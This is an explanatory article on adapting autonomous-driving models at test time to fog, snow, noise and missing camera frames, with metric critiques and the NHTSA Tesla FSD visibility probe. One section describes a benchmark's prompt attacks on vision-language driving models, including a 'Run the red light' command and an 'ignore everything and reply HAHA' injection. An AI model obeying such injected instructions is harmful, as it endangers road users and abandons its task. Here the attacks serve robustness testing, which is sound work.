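# Test-time adaptation of autonomous driving models to corrupted camera images

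## Corrupted camera images and what test-time adaptation changes

Test-time adaptation methods change a trained machine-learning model while it runs, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. In autonomous driving, they aim to recover some of the accuracy a model loses when fog, snow, motion blur, sensor noise or bad exposure makes camera images differ from its training data. Researchers call these degradations corruptions and grade each by severity, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Many of the methods were first developed for image classification, where a model outputs one label per image. A driving model outputs a path for a car to follow, so both the corruption and the adaptation meant to correct for it can affect the steering.

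### Nine crashes in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on these grounds since October 2024. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and it relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the inquiry on 18 March 2026, reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it.

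In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar to rely on cameras alone, and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. It started work on an update to that software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

NHTSA has since upgraded the investigation to an Engineering Analysis, EA26002, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last investigative step before the agency decides. NHTSA (2026) raised its estimate of the vehicles concerned from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754 when it opened the analysis. In July the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which defines reduced visibility as conditions that the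 car cannot clear for itself, such as airborne obscurants or light sources that stop the system from classifying objects properly. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, since wipers and headlights can deal with them. The agency also asks how far away FSD can detect an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla asked for more time on eight questions, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended that deadline to 23 September. The inquiry was still open in the most recent account, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which followed another Tesla crash on 13 October.

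The alleged defect is only that FSD fails to notice that its view has degraded and fails to warn the driver in time. The case shows that this problem occurs on public roads in ordinary weather and sunlight. It doesn't show whether test-time adaptation would help, because NHTSA is not testing whether a model that adjusted its own weights in the fog would have kept track of the vehicle in front.

### From a fogged image to a wrong plan

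An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns sensor input into a planned path, usually performing perception tasks along the way. UniAD, a much-studied example, detects and tracks other road users, maps the lanes, forecasts how those road users will move, and then plans the car's path.

Suppose a van stands 30 metres ahead in fog. The fog lowers the contrast of the image, so the van's dark outline turns grey against a grey road. The first layers of the network convert pixels into features, which are long lists of numbers that later layers use. Numbers that would be large for a crisp outline are now small, and the overall pattern lies outside the range that training covered. A detection head then turns the features into boxes with confidence scores. Because the head was trained on clear-weather patterns, its score for the van drops from, say, 0.90 to 0.55.

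The planner works from this internal picture of the scene. If the van's score falls too low, or its box lands a lane to the left, the planner computes a reasonable path for the wrong scene. *CodeMerge* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cascade for fog, snow and dropped camera frames: perception briefly fails, partly or completely, and the error passes to later stages.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, added Gaussian noise, a random disturbance of every pixel, to images from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. At severity 5, the strongest setting, UniAD's L2 error (the distance between the planned position and the recorded driver's position) rose by about half, from 0.94 to 1.38 metres. Its collision rate, here the share of planned paths that overlap another road user,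 more than tripled, from 0.29% to 0.95%. Both measures are averaged over plans 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead. No car drove the planned paths, because the recording stays the same whatever the model plans.

Fog at the same nominal severity harmed the same model far less, with a position error of 1.03 metres and a collision rate of 0.32%. Snow added only about half as much position error as the noise did, for a total of 1.18 metres, but its collision rate was 0.97%, slightly above that of the noise. So a severity of 5 does not correspond to a fixed amount of damage, and a plan can lead to a collision without straying far on average. These figures are consistent with weakened features and a wrong scene, but they measure only the final plan, so we cannot tell from them which stage failed.

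### The parts and the vocabulary

The *source model* is the model as trained, before any adaptation. Fang and colleagues use the publicly released weights of UniAD or another driving model as their source model.

Adaptation rarely changes all of those weights. It usually targets the *normalisation layer*, which rescales its inputs using their mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. For inputs of 2, 4 and 6, the layer subtracts their mean, 4, and divides by their standard deviation, about 1.63, which gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With a learned scale of 2 and a shift of 1, it then outputs −1.45, 1 and 3.45. Adjusting the scale and shift can strengthen or weaken features without changing the layers that computed them, so it is a relatively small change to the model.

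The share involved is tiny. Fang and colleagues update 30,210 of UniAD's 131.82 million parameters, or about 0.02%. (They put the average over six models at 0.11%, but the counts in their own table work out at roughly a tenth of that; the table's ratios are per thousand.)

With no labels to compare against, the method needs some other quantity to reduce. The commonest is *entropy*, a measure of how undecided a prediction is. For a yes-or-no score q, such as "there is a van here", the formula is

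H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

With natural logarithms, the clear-weather score of 0.90 has an entropy of 0.33. The foggy score of 0.55 has an entropy of 0.69, almost the maximum, which occurs at a score of 0.5. Fang and colleagues likewise describe dense fog or sensor noise as flattening the output probabilities and raising uncertainty. *Entropy minimisation* updates the model so that its predictions become more confident again.

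However, the loss can push an uncertain score either up or down. It pushes a van's score of 0.55, taken by itself, towards 1, and the model recovers the van. If the fog had lowered the score to 0.45, the same loss would have pushed it towards 0, and the model would have grown confident that the road was empty. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can converge on a confident but mistaken reading of the scene.

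A *pseudo-label* is a model's own prediction used as if it were a true label. If the detector outputs a box marked "car" with a score of 0.93 on an unlabelled frame, the method can train the detector on that box. The box provides a location and a size to learn from, whereas entropy measures only how uncertain the prediction is. But if the detector gives a high score to a car that isn't there, training on that box reinforces the error.

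The last term is the *teacher*, a slowly moving average of past model weights that guides or limits the updates. The model that takes the updates is the student. After each step the method computes

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current student,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Fang and colleagues set α to 0.8. If some weight stands at 1.00 in the teacher and an update moves it to 1.10 in the student, the teacher's copy goes to 1.02. Written out over time, the student's latest value counts for 20% of the teacher, the one before it for 16%, the one before that for 12.8%, and so on, so a single bad frame has a limited effect. Yang and colleagues point out the weakness of this arrangement: the coefficients depend only on how old a set of weights is, and not at all on how well the model behaved with it.

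In many continual adaptation methods, the teacher produces the pseudo-labels. Fang and colleagues' method instead uses the teacher only as a reference point, limiting how far the student's parameters can move from the teacher's.

### The update rule

Most of these methods share one rule:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(xₜ; θₜ₋₁).

Here θ stands for the parameters that the method may change, xₜ for the unlabelled input at time t, and L for a loss that needs no labels, such as entropy. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it from θ lowers the loss. The learning rate η is that multiple. Ordinary training updates networks in the same way, but with labels.

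A single step on the foggy van shows the scale of the thing. A score of 0.55 comes from feeding the number 0.2 into the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that one shift parameter adds directly to that 0.2. The gradient of the entropy with respect to this parameter is then about −0.05. With a learning rate of 0.01 the parameter rises by 0.0005, and the van's score hardly moves. (Fang and colleagues use the same learning rate but with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient, so their actual steps differ from this plain subtraction.)

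In *continual adaptation*, the parameters after one frame are the starting point for the next, so small updates accumulate. A few hundred in a consistent direction can add up to a meaningful correction for fog, but updates in a wrong direction accumulate too. Successive frames of a drive are very similar, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the next, and the errors do not average out as they might over a shuffled set of unrelated photographs.

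The rule does not specify what may go into the loss, but those inputs are strictly limited. At time t, the method may use the current frame, earlier frames and the vehicle's own motion up to that moment. It may not use human annotations, later frames or the path the recorded driver went on to take. Researchers use these only afterwards, to score the result. A method that used the next three seconds of a recording would score very well on nuScenes, but it could not run in a car because that data would not exist yet.

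Observed motion provides a training target without human annotation, because the car measures its own movement. Suppose that half a second ago the model planned for the car to be 5.0 metres further along by now, but the car's sensors show that it moved only 4.2 metres. Squaring the 0.8-metre gap gives a loss of 0.64. Fang and colleagues add this kind of loss to entropy, because entropy alone does not directly measure how an update affects the plan. They run the old frame through the model again and adjust the parameters to bring the old prediction closer to the observed motion. The model then uses the resulting parameters to make its next plan.

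In a recorded drive, the observed motion is the recorded driver's, so the loss carries some information about how a competent person handled the last moment. But when the model steers the car, the observed motion follows largely from the model's own earlier plans, so the loss would be small even if the model planned badly, as long as the car drove exactly as planned.

### Domain adaptation and test-time training

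*Domain adaptation* also addresses a mismatch between training data and actual use, but it does so before the model goes into service. Developers collect images from the new conditions, typically without labels, and train the model with both the ordinary supervised loss on the labelled source images and an alignment loss that makes the features of old and new images resemble each other. This is a sensible plan for a fleet that will move to a foggy coast next year, but it doesn't help a car that unexpectedly drives into a dust cloud, because there is no target data to train on. Training on artificially corrupted images, another common precaution, also depends on developers choosing the right corruptions in advance.

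*Test-time training* updates the model during use, on unlabelled inputs, but it often requires changes to the original training. In the classic version, engineers add a second task that needs no human labelling. They rotate each image by a known angle and train the network to predict the angle alongside its main output. During use, the network continues the rotation task on each incoming image, and the resulting gradient adjusts the layers that both tasks share. Someone who has only the finished weights of a driving model would have to retrain it to add such a task, whereas *fully test-time adaptation* starts from the released weights as they are.

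The line between test-time training and test-time adaptation is not always sharp. Fang and colleagues classify Centaur, a recent method for driving models, as test-time training. But Centaur groups the planner's candidate trajectories by direction and minimises the entropy over the groups, which makes it much closer to entropy-minimisation methods than to methods that predict how far an image has been rotated.

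## Choosing the corrupted test data

To measure whether adaptation helps, researchers need two versions of the same drive, one that the source model handles well and one that it handles badly. They usually make the second version by running a filter over clear images. This takes little work and isolates the effect of the image, but what counts as "fog" then depends on the filter. Three groups that tested the same planner in fog without adaptation reported collision rates of 0.105%, 0.12% and 0.763%.

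### Where the images come from

Most of the filters come from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took the validation photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, and applied 15 corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage), each at five severities. A corrupted photograph keeps the label of the original, so it needs no new annotation, and any fall in accuracy comes from the filter alone. Other researchers later released imagecorruptions, a software library that applies the filters to images of any size. Fang and colleagues use it for their fog, snow and brightness tests.

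The driving sets apply similar filters to recorded drives. At least three different sets are called nuScenes-C. Xie and colleagues built theirs for cameras, with eight corruptions at three severities: motion blur, colour quantisation, low light, excess brightness, snow, fog, camera crash and lost frames. Dong and colleagues (2023) drew on 27 corruptions of cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), at five severities, and some of these distort objects or misalign the sensors instead of degrading the image. Kong and colleagues' nuScenes-C corrupts only lidar. Dong's and Kong's groups also each made a set called KITTI-C. Yang and colleagues use Xie's nuScenes-C for their camera tests and Kong's KITTI-C for lidar, so their KITTI-C results don't apply to foggy camera images.

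ACDC, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool released in 2021, contains about 4,000 images recorded from a car in fog, rain, snow and darkness, each paired with an image of roughly the same place in good conditions. Annotators labelled the class of every pixel, so you can test whether a model still recognises the road and the pedestrians in real rather than simulated fog. But the dataset has no 3D boxes around other road users, so you can't check a planned path for collisions.

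SHIFT (2022) is a driving dataset made in the CARLA simulator. Fog can thicken or the sun can set within a sequence, which makes the dataset useful for testing whether a method can adapt to gradual change. However, a model trained on real images has to cope with the change to simulated images as well as the changing conditions.

Fang and colleagues also added Gaussian noise at severity 5 to the camera inputs of two planning benchmarks. NAVSIM simulates the planned path in real recorded scenes, where other road users move as they did in the recording. In Bench2Drive, the model steers a simulated car through CARLA, so each new image depends on the model's earlier actions. Bench2Drive is the only one of these options in which a corrupted image can cause a bad manoeuvre that leads to another unfamiliar image. So far, this evidence covers noise but not weather.

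### How the filters work

ImageNet-C adds Gaussian noise to each pixel independently. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the noise has a standard deviation that rises from 0.08 at severity 1 to 0.38 at severity 5. If a dark van has a brightness of 0.2 and the road behind it 0.4, the standard deviation at severity 5 is almost twice the difference between them.

*Motion blur* replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours along a line, as if the camera had moved during the exposure. Averaging over a 15-pixel line with equal weights reduces the contrast of a one-pixel-wide post to a fifteenth of its original value. In a real car, the length of the blur depends on the object's distance and the camera's direction, but the standard filter blurs the whole image in the same way.

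The ImageNet-C *fog* filter generates a cloudy random texture, adds it to the image, and rescales the result so that it doesn't overflow. At severity 5 the texture has a weight of 3, so for an image whose brightest pixel is 1,

foggy pixel = (clear pixel + 3 × texture) / 4.

The filter reduces the contrast between van and road from 0.2 to 0.05, or 25% of its original value, wherever the van is. In real fog, contrast falls by a factor of exp(−βd), where d is the distance and β the density of the fog. If visibility is 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, so a van 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and a van 80 metres away keeps 9%. The filter therefore removes too much contrast from nearby objects and too little from distant ones, and planning depends on detecting distant objects early.

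The *snow* filter draws random specks, enlarges them, smears them into streaks and lays them over a whitened image. Snow does more harm than fog in most of these tests, perhaps because fog mostly removes edges, while snow also adds false ones. A basic *low-light* filter multiplies the pixel values by a number below 1, and better ones also add noise, because a real sensor collects few photons in the dark. *Colour quantisation* reduces the number of shades, as a cheap or failing image encoder might.

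Other software generates corruptions with the same names differently. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses fog from the imgaug library at levels 1, 3 and 5, combined with a grey mask of 10%, 30% or 50%. For "motion", it sets a zoom factor of 2, 4 or 6 instead of a smear length.

### Degraded images and missing images

Camera crash and lost frames are a different kind of fault, in which images are missing. In a camera crash, one or more of the car's cameras produce no images for a stretch of the drive. With lost frames, individual images drop out at random. Test sets usually replace each missing image with a black one.

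A van in a foggy image is still faintly visible, and changing the model's scale and shift parameters could amplify that signal. If the image is black, no change to the weights can recover the missing pixels, though the model can still use other cameras, earlier frames or what it has learned about traffic.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of corruptions matters a great deal. They tested SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that represents the scene as a short list of objects and lane markings, on Xie's eight corruptions. Averaged over these, the collision rate fell from 0.271% without adaptation to 0.255% with their method, CodeMerge, which merges earlier versions of the model. If you split their figures by type of fault, the rate fell from 0.219% to 0.124% for the six degraded-image corruptions but rose from 0.429% to 0.646% for the two missing-image faults. The two other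 adaptation methods they tested also raised the collision rate for both missing-image faults.

At the same time, the position error for the missing images and the detection errors fell slightly, so those scores would not have revealed the problem. If a benchmark reports only the average over all eight corruptions, readers can't see that it combines a large gain and a large loss.

### One planner, three kinds of fog

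SparseDrive's results can also be compared across papers. Yang and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and *EvoPSF* (Jin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) all tested it on recorded nuScenes drives with artificial fog and snow. The figures below are for SparseDrive before any adaptation.

| Source | Fog: L2 error, collision rate | Snow: L2 error, collision rate | Weather generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0.63 m, 0.105% | 0.89 m, 0.431% | Xie's nuScenes-C, highest severity |
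| Fang and colleagues | 0.63 m, 0.12% | 0.85 m, 0.49% | imagecorruptions, severity 5 |
| Jin and colleagues | 1.61 m, 0.763% | 1.62 m, 1.084% | Not named in the main text |

Differences in scoring are the most obvious possible explanation, and they can produce gaps of this size. In Fang and colleagues' main results, SparseDrive has a position error of 1.50 metres and a collision rate of 1.30% under Gaussian noise. For those results, they scored only the endpoint at each time horizon, on frames with a complete 3-second future. Elsewhere in the same paper, the same model under the same noise averages a position error of 0.78 metres, and the accompanying percentages imply a collision rate of about 0.41%.

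But I doubt that scoring explains the difference in fog, because a stricter scoring rule should also have raised the clear-weather figures, and those agree. On clear images, Jin and colleagues' SparseDrive had a position error of 0.61 metres and a collision rate of 0.097%. Fang and colleagues' version, after adapting on clear images, had 0.62 metres and 0.08%. The results differ only when fog or snow is added, and not by the same amount. Jin's collision rate is about seven times Yang's in fog, but only two and a half times in snow.

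So the images themselves are the most likely cause. Jin and colleagues may have used thicker fog, but they name neither the generator nor the severity in their main text. Papers also often omit two other details that could matter. One is whether the filter runs before or after the software shrinks the image for the model. If the filter runs first, halving the width and height averages four pixels into one, which halves the strength of independent noise. The other is whether the filter draws a new fog texture for every frame. SparseDrive carries information over from earlier frames, so a texture that changes twice a second could disturb it more than a fixed one.

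Results on unfiltered images support the same conclusion. Both groups also trained SparseDrive on drives from Boston and tested it in Singapore without altering the images. Jin and colleagues report a planning error of 1.20 metres and a collision rate of 0.38%. Fang and colleagues report 1.06 to 1.32 metres and 0.10% to 0.51% across three parts of the city. These results are in the same range, even though the groups trained their models separately. On each group's own simulated fog, the collision rates differ by a factor of six.

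The close match between Yang and Fang deserves some caution as well. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 frames, so 0.105% is roughly six colliding plans per time horizon and 0.12% is seven. On excess brightness the two groups disagree, with 0.126% for Yang and 0.20% for Fang. UniAD gives another mismatch. Fang's fog at severity 5 barely moved its collision rate, from 0.29% to 0.32%, but Liao's fog took it from 0.13% to 0.56%, even as an average over mild, medium and hard fog. (Here the clear-weather figures already differ, so scoring probably plays some part.)

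You can't rank adaptation methods by comparing their fog scores across papers. The choice of fog changes SparseDrive's collision rate by about 0.65 percentage points, whereas EvoPSF, which adapts the model when its planner is uncertain, lowered the rate by only 0.014 points in the fog it was tested on.

### Whether artificial weather predicts real weather

None of these four papers checks its artificial weather against real weather. In Fang's and Jin's camera tests, the only shift that isn't artificial is the change of city.

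*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic corruptions often carried over little or not at all to naturally occurring shifts. The study did not cover driving or test-time adaptation, so its finding is only a reason to run the equivalent experiment, which would test the same planner and adaptation method in both artificial and recorded fog.

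Artificial fog creates an additional problem with the labels for planning. Adding fog to a photograph doesn't move the objects in it, so their labels stay correct, but the recorded path comes from someone who drove at a speed suited to a clear day. A planner that sensibly slowed down in the fog would end up behind the recorded position, and its L2 error would go up. A test with artificial fog can therefore show whether a model still drives as it would in good visibility, but not whether it drives well in fog.

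### A benchmark for vision-language driving models

RoboDriveBench, by Liao and colleagues, tests driving systems built on vision-language models, which take images and a written prompt and produce text. These systems write out their planned path as coordinates, so unlike UniAD and SparseDrive, they may produce output that isn't a path at all.

The benchmark corrupts nuScenes validation data in 11 ways, with 5,689 frames for each. Six are sensor corruptions (darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion), at three severities, and all but darkness affect the lidar as well as the cameras. The other five damage the prompt. Liao and colleagues scramble characters, delete words, append a driver's command such as "Run the red light", add passengers' chatter, or insert an instruction to ignore everything and reply "HAHA". (They give a total of 64,559 predictions per evaluation, but 11 × 5,689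 is 62,579.)

The usual metrics skip a frame when there is no valid path to score, so a model could improve its average by failing on the hard frames. Liao and colleagues therefore propose two metrics with a penalty for failed outputs. Mean corruption L2, or MCL2, is

MCL2 = (L2 error on corrupted data / L2 error on clean data) × (1 + invalid outputs / all samples).

Mean corruption collision (MCC) is calculated the same way, but with collision rates instead of L2 errors. A value of 100% means corruption did not worsen performance.

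The penalty for failed frames is too small, because even a model that failed on nearly every frame would only double its score. Under the "HAHA" attack, RoboDriveVLM, the multi-sensor model proposed in the same paper, produced no valid path in 2,916 of 5,689 frames, more than half. On the remaining frames, its collision rate was 0.10%, lower than its clean rate of 0.14%. The lower collision rate nearly cancels the penalty, giving an MCC of 101%, which makes the attack look harmless.

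Dividing by the clean score also penalises models that start out well. In darkness, UniAD had a lower collision rate (0.35%) than OpenEMMA (0.55%), a vision-language system that Liao and colleagues reimplemented. Yet UniAD's MCC was 269%, against 96% for OpenEMMA, because UniAD's clean rate was 0.13% and OpenEMMA's was 0.58%. Liao and colleagues conclude that language-driven models are more robust to sensor corruption, but their relative metrics make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The raw rates and the count of invalid outputs, which they also publish, are more informative.

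RoboDriveVLM, which can plan from cameras alone, from lidar alone or from all its sensors together, also has an adaptation method. The method generates all three plans, picks the one with the highest probability under the model, and trains the model towards it. In fog, this lowered the collision rate from 0.17% to 0.14%, a difference of about two plans out of 5,689, but raised the L2 error from 0.41 to 0.44 metres. The method had a much larger effect under the "HAHA" attack, where invalid outputs dropped from 2,916 to 32.

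However, Liao and colleagues update the model on 32 test samples before evaluating it. Since every attack uses the same sentence, the model has presumably already adapted to that sentence when scoring begins. A car that meets a new fault on the road has had no chance to adapt to it beforehand.

### Setting up the test

*Corruption type* is the first choice, because it determines which conditions the result applies to. Of the eight corruptions in Yang and colleagues' tests, lost frames were the worst for SparseDrive's collision rate and fog was the mildest. Testing a method only in fog is therefore an easy test, even though fog is the condition in NHTSA's investigation that people think of first. It also matters whether the fault affects the signals used for adaptation. Fang and colleagues include one condition that combines motion blur with errors in the car's measured position and heading,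 so their method learns from an incorrect target.

A higher severity level doesn't always do more damage, even within one corruption. In Fang's combined condition, UniAD's position error was 1.85 metres at level 2 and 1.68 metres at level 3, even though the position and heading errors in the input were larger at level 3. Averages over severities can also mislead. RoboDriveVLM's L2 error was 0.39 metres on clean data, 0.39 and 0.40 in mild and medium darkness, and 0.91 in the hardest setting. Almost all of the increase came from the hardest setting, which the average of 0.57 doesn't show. It is better to report each level separately and to give the source model's clean and corrupted scores beside every adapted score.

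*Onset* can be abrupt or gradual. In most of these tests, the corruption is at full strength from the first frame. Fang and colleagues also ran a gradual version, in which contrast loss grew over 10 frames and receded over the next 10 while the model kept its adapted parameters. The second half is useful because it tests whether a model that has adapted to bad images can cope with good ones again. At two frames per second, the usual rate for nuScenes planning, the full sequence lasts about ten seconds.

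*Stream length* limits how much adaptation can help or harm a model. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, or roughly 40 frames. In Fang's tests on UniAD, adaptation recovered none of the lost accuracy in the first five frames and 27% of it by frames 31 to 35, so a shorter stream would have made the method look worse. But 40 frames are far too few to reveal gradual damage from adaptation. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the continual adaptation method CoTTA in 2022, ran a model through ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images ten times, for a total of about 16,000 images.

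Finally, the *reset rule* determines when the model returns to its source weights. Fang and colleagues reset at the end of every scene on nuScenes and after every sample on NAVSIM. Each NAVSIM sample allows only three observations and one update, so errors cannot build up. The dataset also supplies the scene boundaries, which a two-hour drive would lack, so a method that needs resets must work out when to reset from the unlabelled images and the car's own motion.

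## Scoring an adapted driving model

Errors in camera images can cause errors in the detected boxes, the planned path and, if a car follows that path, its driving. Each stage has its own scores, and a method can improve one stage while making the next worse. CodeMerge, for example, lowered detection errors but increased collisions when images were missing. Researchers usually summarise the benefit of adaptation as a recovery rate, and how informative that rate is depends on the score used to calculate it.

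### Pixels and boxes

Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel. Their usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average over all classes of

IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + wrongly added pixels + missed pixels).

If a van covers 1,000 pixels and the model labels 800 of them as vehicle, but also labels 200 road pixels as vehicle, the IoU is 800/1,200, or 67%. Within a class, every pixel counts the same. A van 80 metres away covers about one sixty-fourth as many pixels as the same van at 10 metres, so a model could miss most distant vehicles in fog with little change in its mIoU.

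*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) defined the standard scores for 3D detection on its dataset. A predicted box counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance, measured on the ground plane, of the centre of a real object of the same class. *Average precision* (AP) summarises how precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, changes as lower-confidence boxes are included and more of the real objects are found. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over ten classes and distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

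AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their level. If fog lowered every score without changing the order, mAP would stay the same, but a planner that ignores boxes scored below 0.5 might discard many more of them. Entropy minimisation could also make a model much more confident without changing its mAP.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) includes five errors for the boxes that match an object: position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing.

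NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − min(1, error)) over the five errors] / 10

MonoDIS, a camera-only detector from the 2019 nuScenes challenge, had an mAP of 30.4% and errors of 0.74 metres, 0.26, 0.55 radians, 1.55 metres per second and 0.13. Its NDS is therefore (1.52 + 2.32) / 10, or 38.4%. The velocity term contributes nothing, because the formula caps each error at 1. If fog doubled this detector's velocity error, its NDS would not change, and a method that reversed the increase would not raise the score.

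Neither score accounts for whether an object affects the plan. A nuScenes frame contains an average of 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians, and the right plan may depend on just one of them.

### Planned paths on recorded drives

L2 error is the distance between the planned and recorded positions, but researchers disagree about which positions to include. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) uses the code of ST-P3, an early end-to-end planner, which averages the distance over all waypoints up to 1, 2 or 3 seconds. Other groups use only the waypoints at exactly 1, 2 and 3 seconds. If a plan misses by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres at half-second steps, its L2 error averaged over the three horizons is 0.54 metres under the first convention and 1.10 metres under the second.

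Both conventions give a one-metre error the same score whether the car stops early or drifts into the oncoming lane. L2 error also penalises safe paths that differ from the recorded driver's.

The open-loop collision rate addresses part of this problem. The software places a box the size of the car at each planned waypoint and checks whether it overlaps the box of a vehicle or pedestrian in the recording. Those road users can't brake or swerve in response to the plan, and the standard check ignores the edge of the road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added a check for road boundaries. A rule that continued straight at the current speed had a collision rate of 1.08%, less than twice UniAD's 0.62%, but it hit road boundaries five times as often (8.62% against 1.72%).

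The collision check also varies between groups. Some implementations draw the scene on a grid of half-metre cells, which can produce false overlaps. Li and colleagues used 10-centimetre cells for this reason. They report a collision rate of 0.62% for UniAD on uncorrupted images, whereas Fang and colleagues report 0.29% and Liao and colleagues 0.13%.

A more serious problem for testing adaptation is that a planner can score well without using its cameras. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. They trained a small network that received only the car's own motion and a driving command. Its L2 error was 0.35 metres and its collision rate was 0.37%. A version of UniAD whose planner also received the car's motion had the same collision rate and a larger L2 error, 0.46 metres. When they gave VAD, another end-to-end planner, blank images, its perception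 failed completely but its planning scores barely changed. A planner that scores well on corrupted images may therefore be relying on the car's motion data, in which case adapting its perception would barely improve its scores.

### Scores from simulated driving

NAVSIM simulates four seconds of driving along each planned path. *NAVSIM* (2024) defines the resulting score, PDMS (short for Predictive Driver Model Score), as

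PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

NC, the collision term, is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP compares the car's progress with what a rule-based planner could safely achieve, TTC is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision, and C measures comfort. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and gets full marks on every other term scores 0.92. The same plan scores 0.50 if it has a near miss and 0 if it causes a collision with another car.

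NAVSIM computes this score for each scene and then averages the scores. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to subscores that are already averages. For UniAD, this would give a PDMS of 79.3 instead of the actual 83.4. The difference is about five times the largest PDMS gain in Fang and colleagues' adaptation tests.

The model plans only once per scene, so PDMS cannot measure how one bad manoeuvre leads to the next. The score also leaves out traffic lights and some collisions from behind, so a fault in the rear camera may have little effect on the score.

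Bench2Drive does let errors accumulate, because the model steers throughout the route. Its driving score is

driving score = average over routes of (percentage of route completed × all penalty factors).

*SafeDrive* (2026) lists the factors as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for anything else, and 0.70 for running a red light, running out of time or driving too slowly. A car that completes its route but hits another vehicle scores 60, and so does a car that drives 60% of the route without incident and then stops permanently. To tell these apart, you need the share of routes with a collision and the success rate, which is the share of routes completed in time without a violation.

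The older CARLA rules include a penalty for slow driving in the driving score. Bench2Drive leaves this penalty out and reports speed relative to nearby traffic as a separate Efficiency score, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that the planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under the CARLA rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's. If adaptation makes a car drive more slowly, Bench2Drive's driving score may not penalise it.

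Wang and colleagues also compared published results to see which scores predict driving in CARLA. L2 error predicted it poorly across seven planners. They report a rank correlation with the driving score of −0.36, though it works out at −0.14 from the numbers in their table, and a reliable predictor would be close to −1. PDMS did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. But these correlations compare different planners, so they don't establish that a half-point gain in PDMS after adaptation would make the same planner drive better.

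### The recovery rate

Fang and colleagues express the benefit of adaptation as the share of the damage that it undoes:

recovery rate = (corrupted − adapted) / (corrupted − clean).

UniAD's collision rate was 0.29% on clean images, 0.95% with severe Gaussian noise and 0.72% after adaptation to the noise. The recovery rate is (0.95 − 0.72) / (0.95 − 0.29), or 34.8%. The adapted model's collision rate is still about 2.5 times the rate on clean images.

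The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 annotated frames, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), so the three rates correspond to roughly 17, 57 and 43 colliding plans per time horizon. Noise added about 40 colliding plans, and adaptation removed about 14. In fog, UniAD had almost the same recovery rate, 33.3%, but its collision rate fell only from 0.32% to 0.31%, a difference of less than one plan per horizon.

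A recovery rate of 0% means that adaptation didn't help, and a negative rate means that it made the model worse. Rates above 100% occur when the adapted model scores better than the source model did on clean images, but they often reflect a small denominator. On ten Bench2Drive routes, noise lowered the driving score of a planner called TCP-traj from 54.56 to 52.14, and adaptation raised it to 56.01, a recovery rate of 160%. (The formula also works when higher scores are better, because both differences change sign.) The gain was 3.87 points, slightly less than the 4 points that avoiding a single vehicle collision on an otherwise perfect route adds to a ten-route average.

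### Averages of ratios

Small denominators also distort averages across models. Fang and colleagues' method, P²-TTA, has a mean L2 recovery of 36.4% over six planners under Gaussian noise. The table shows how much error the noise added for each planner and how much of that error adaptation removed.

| Planner | Added by noise | Removed by adaptation | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 2.01 m | 0.69 m | 34.3% |
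| UniAD | 0.44 m | 0.13 m | 29.5% |
| SparseDrive | 0.37 m | 0.10 m | 26.5% |
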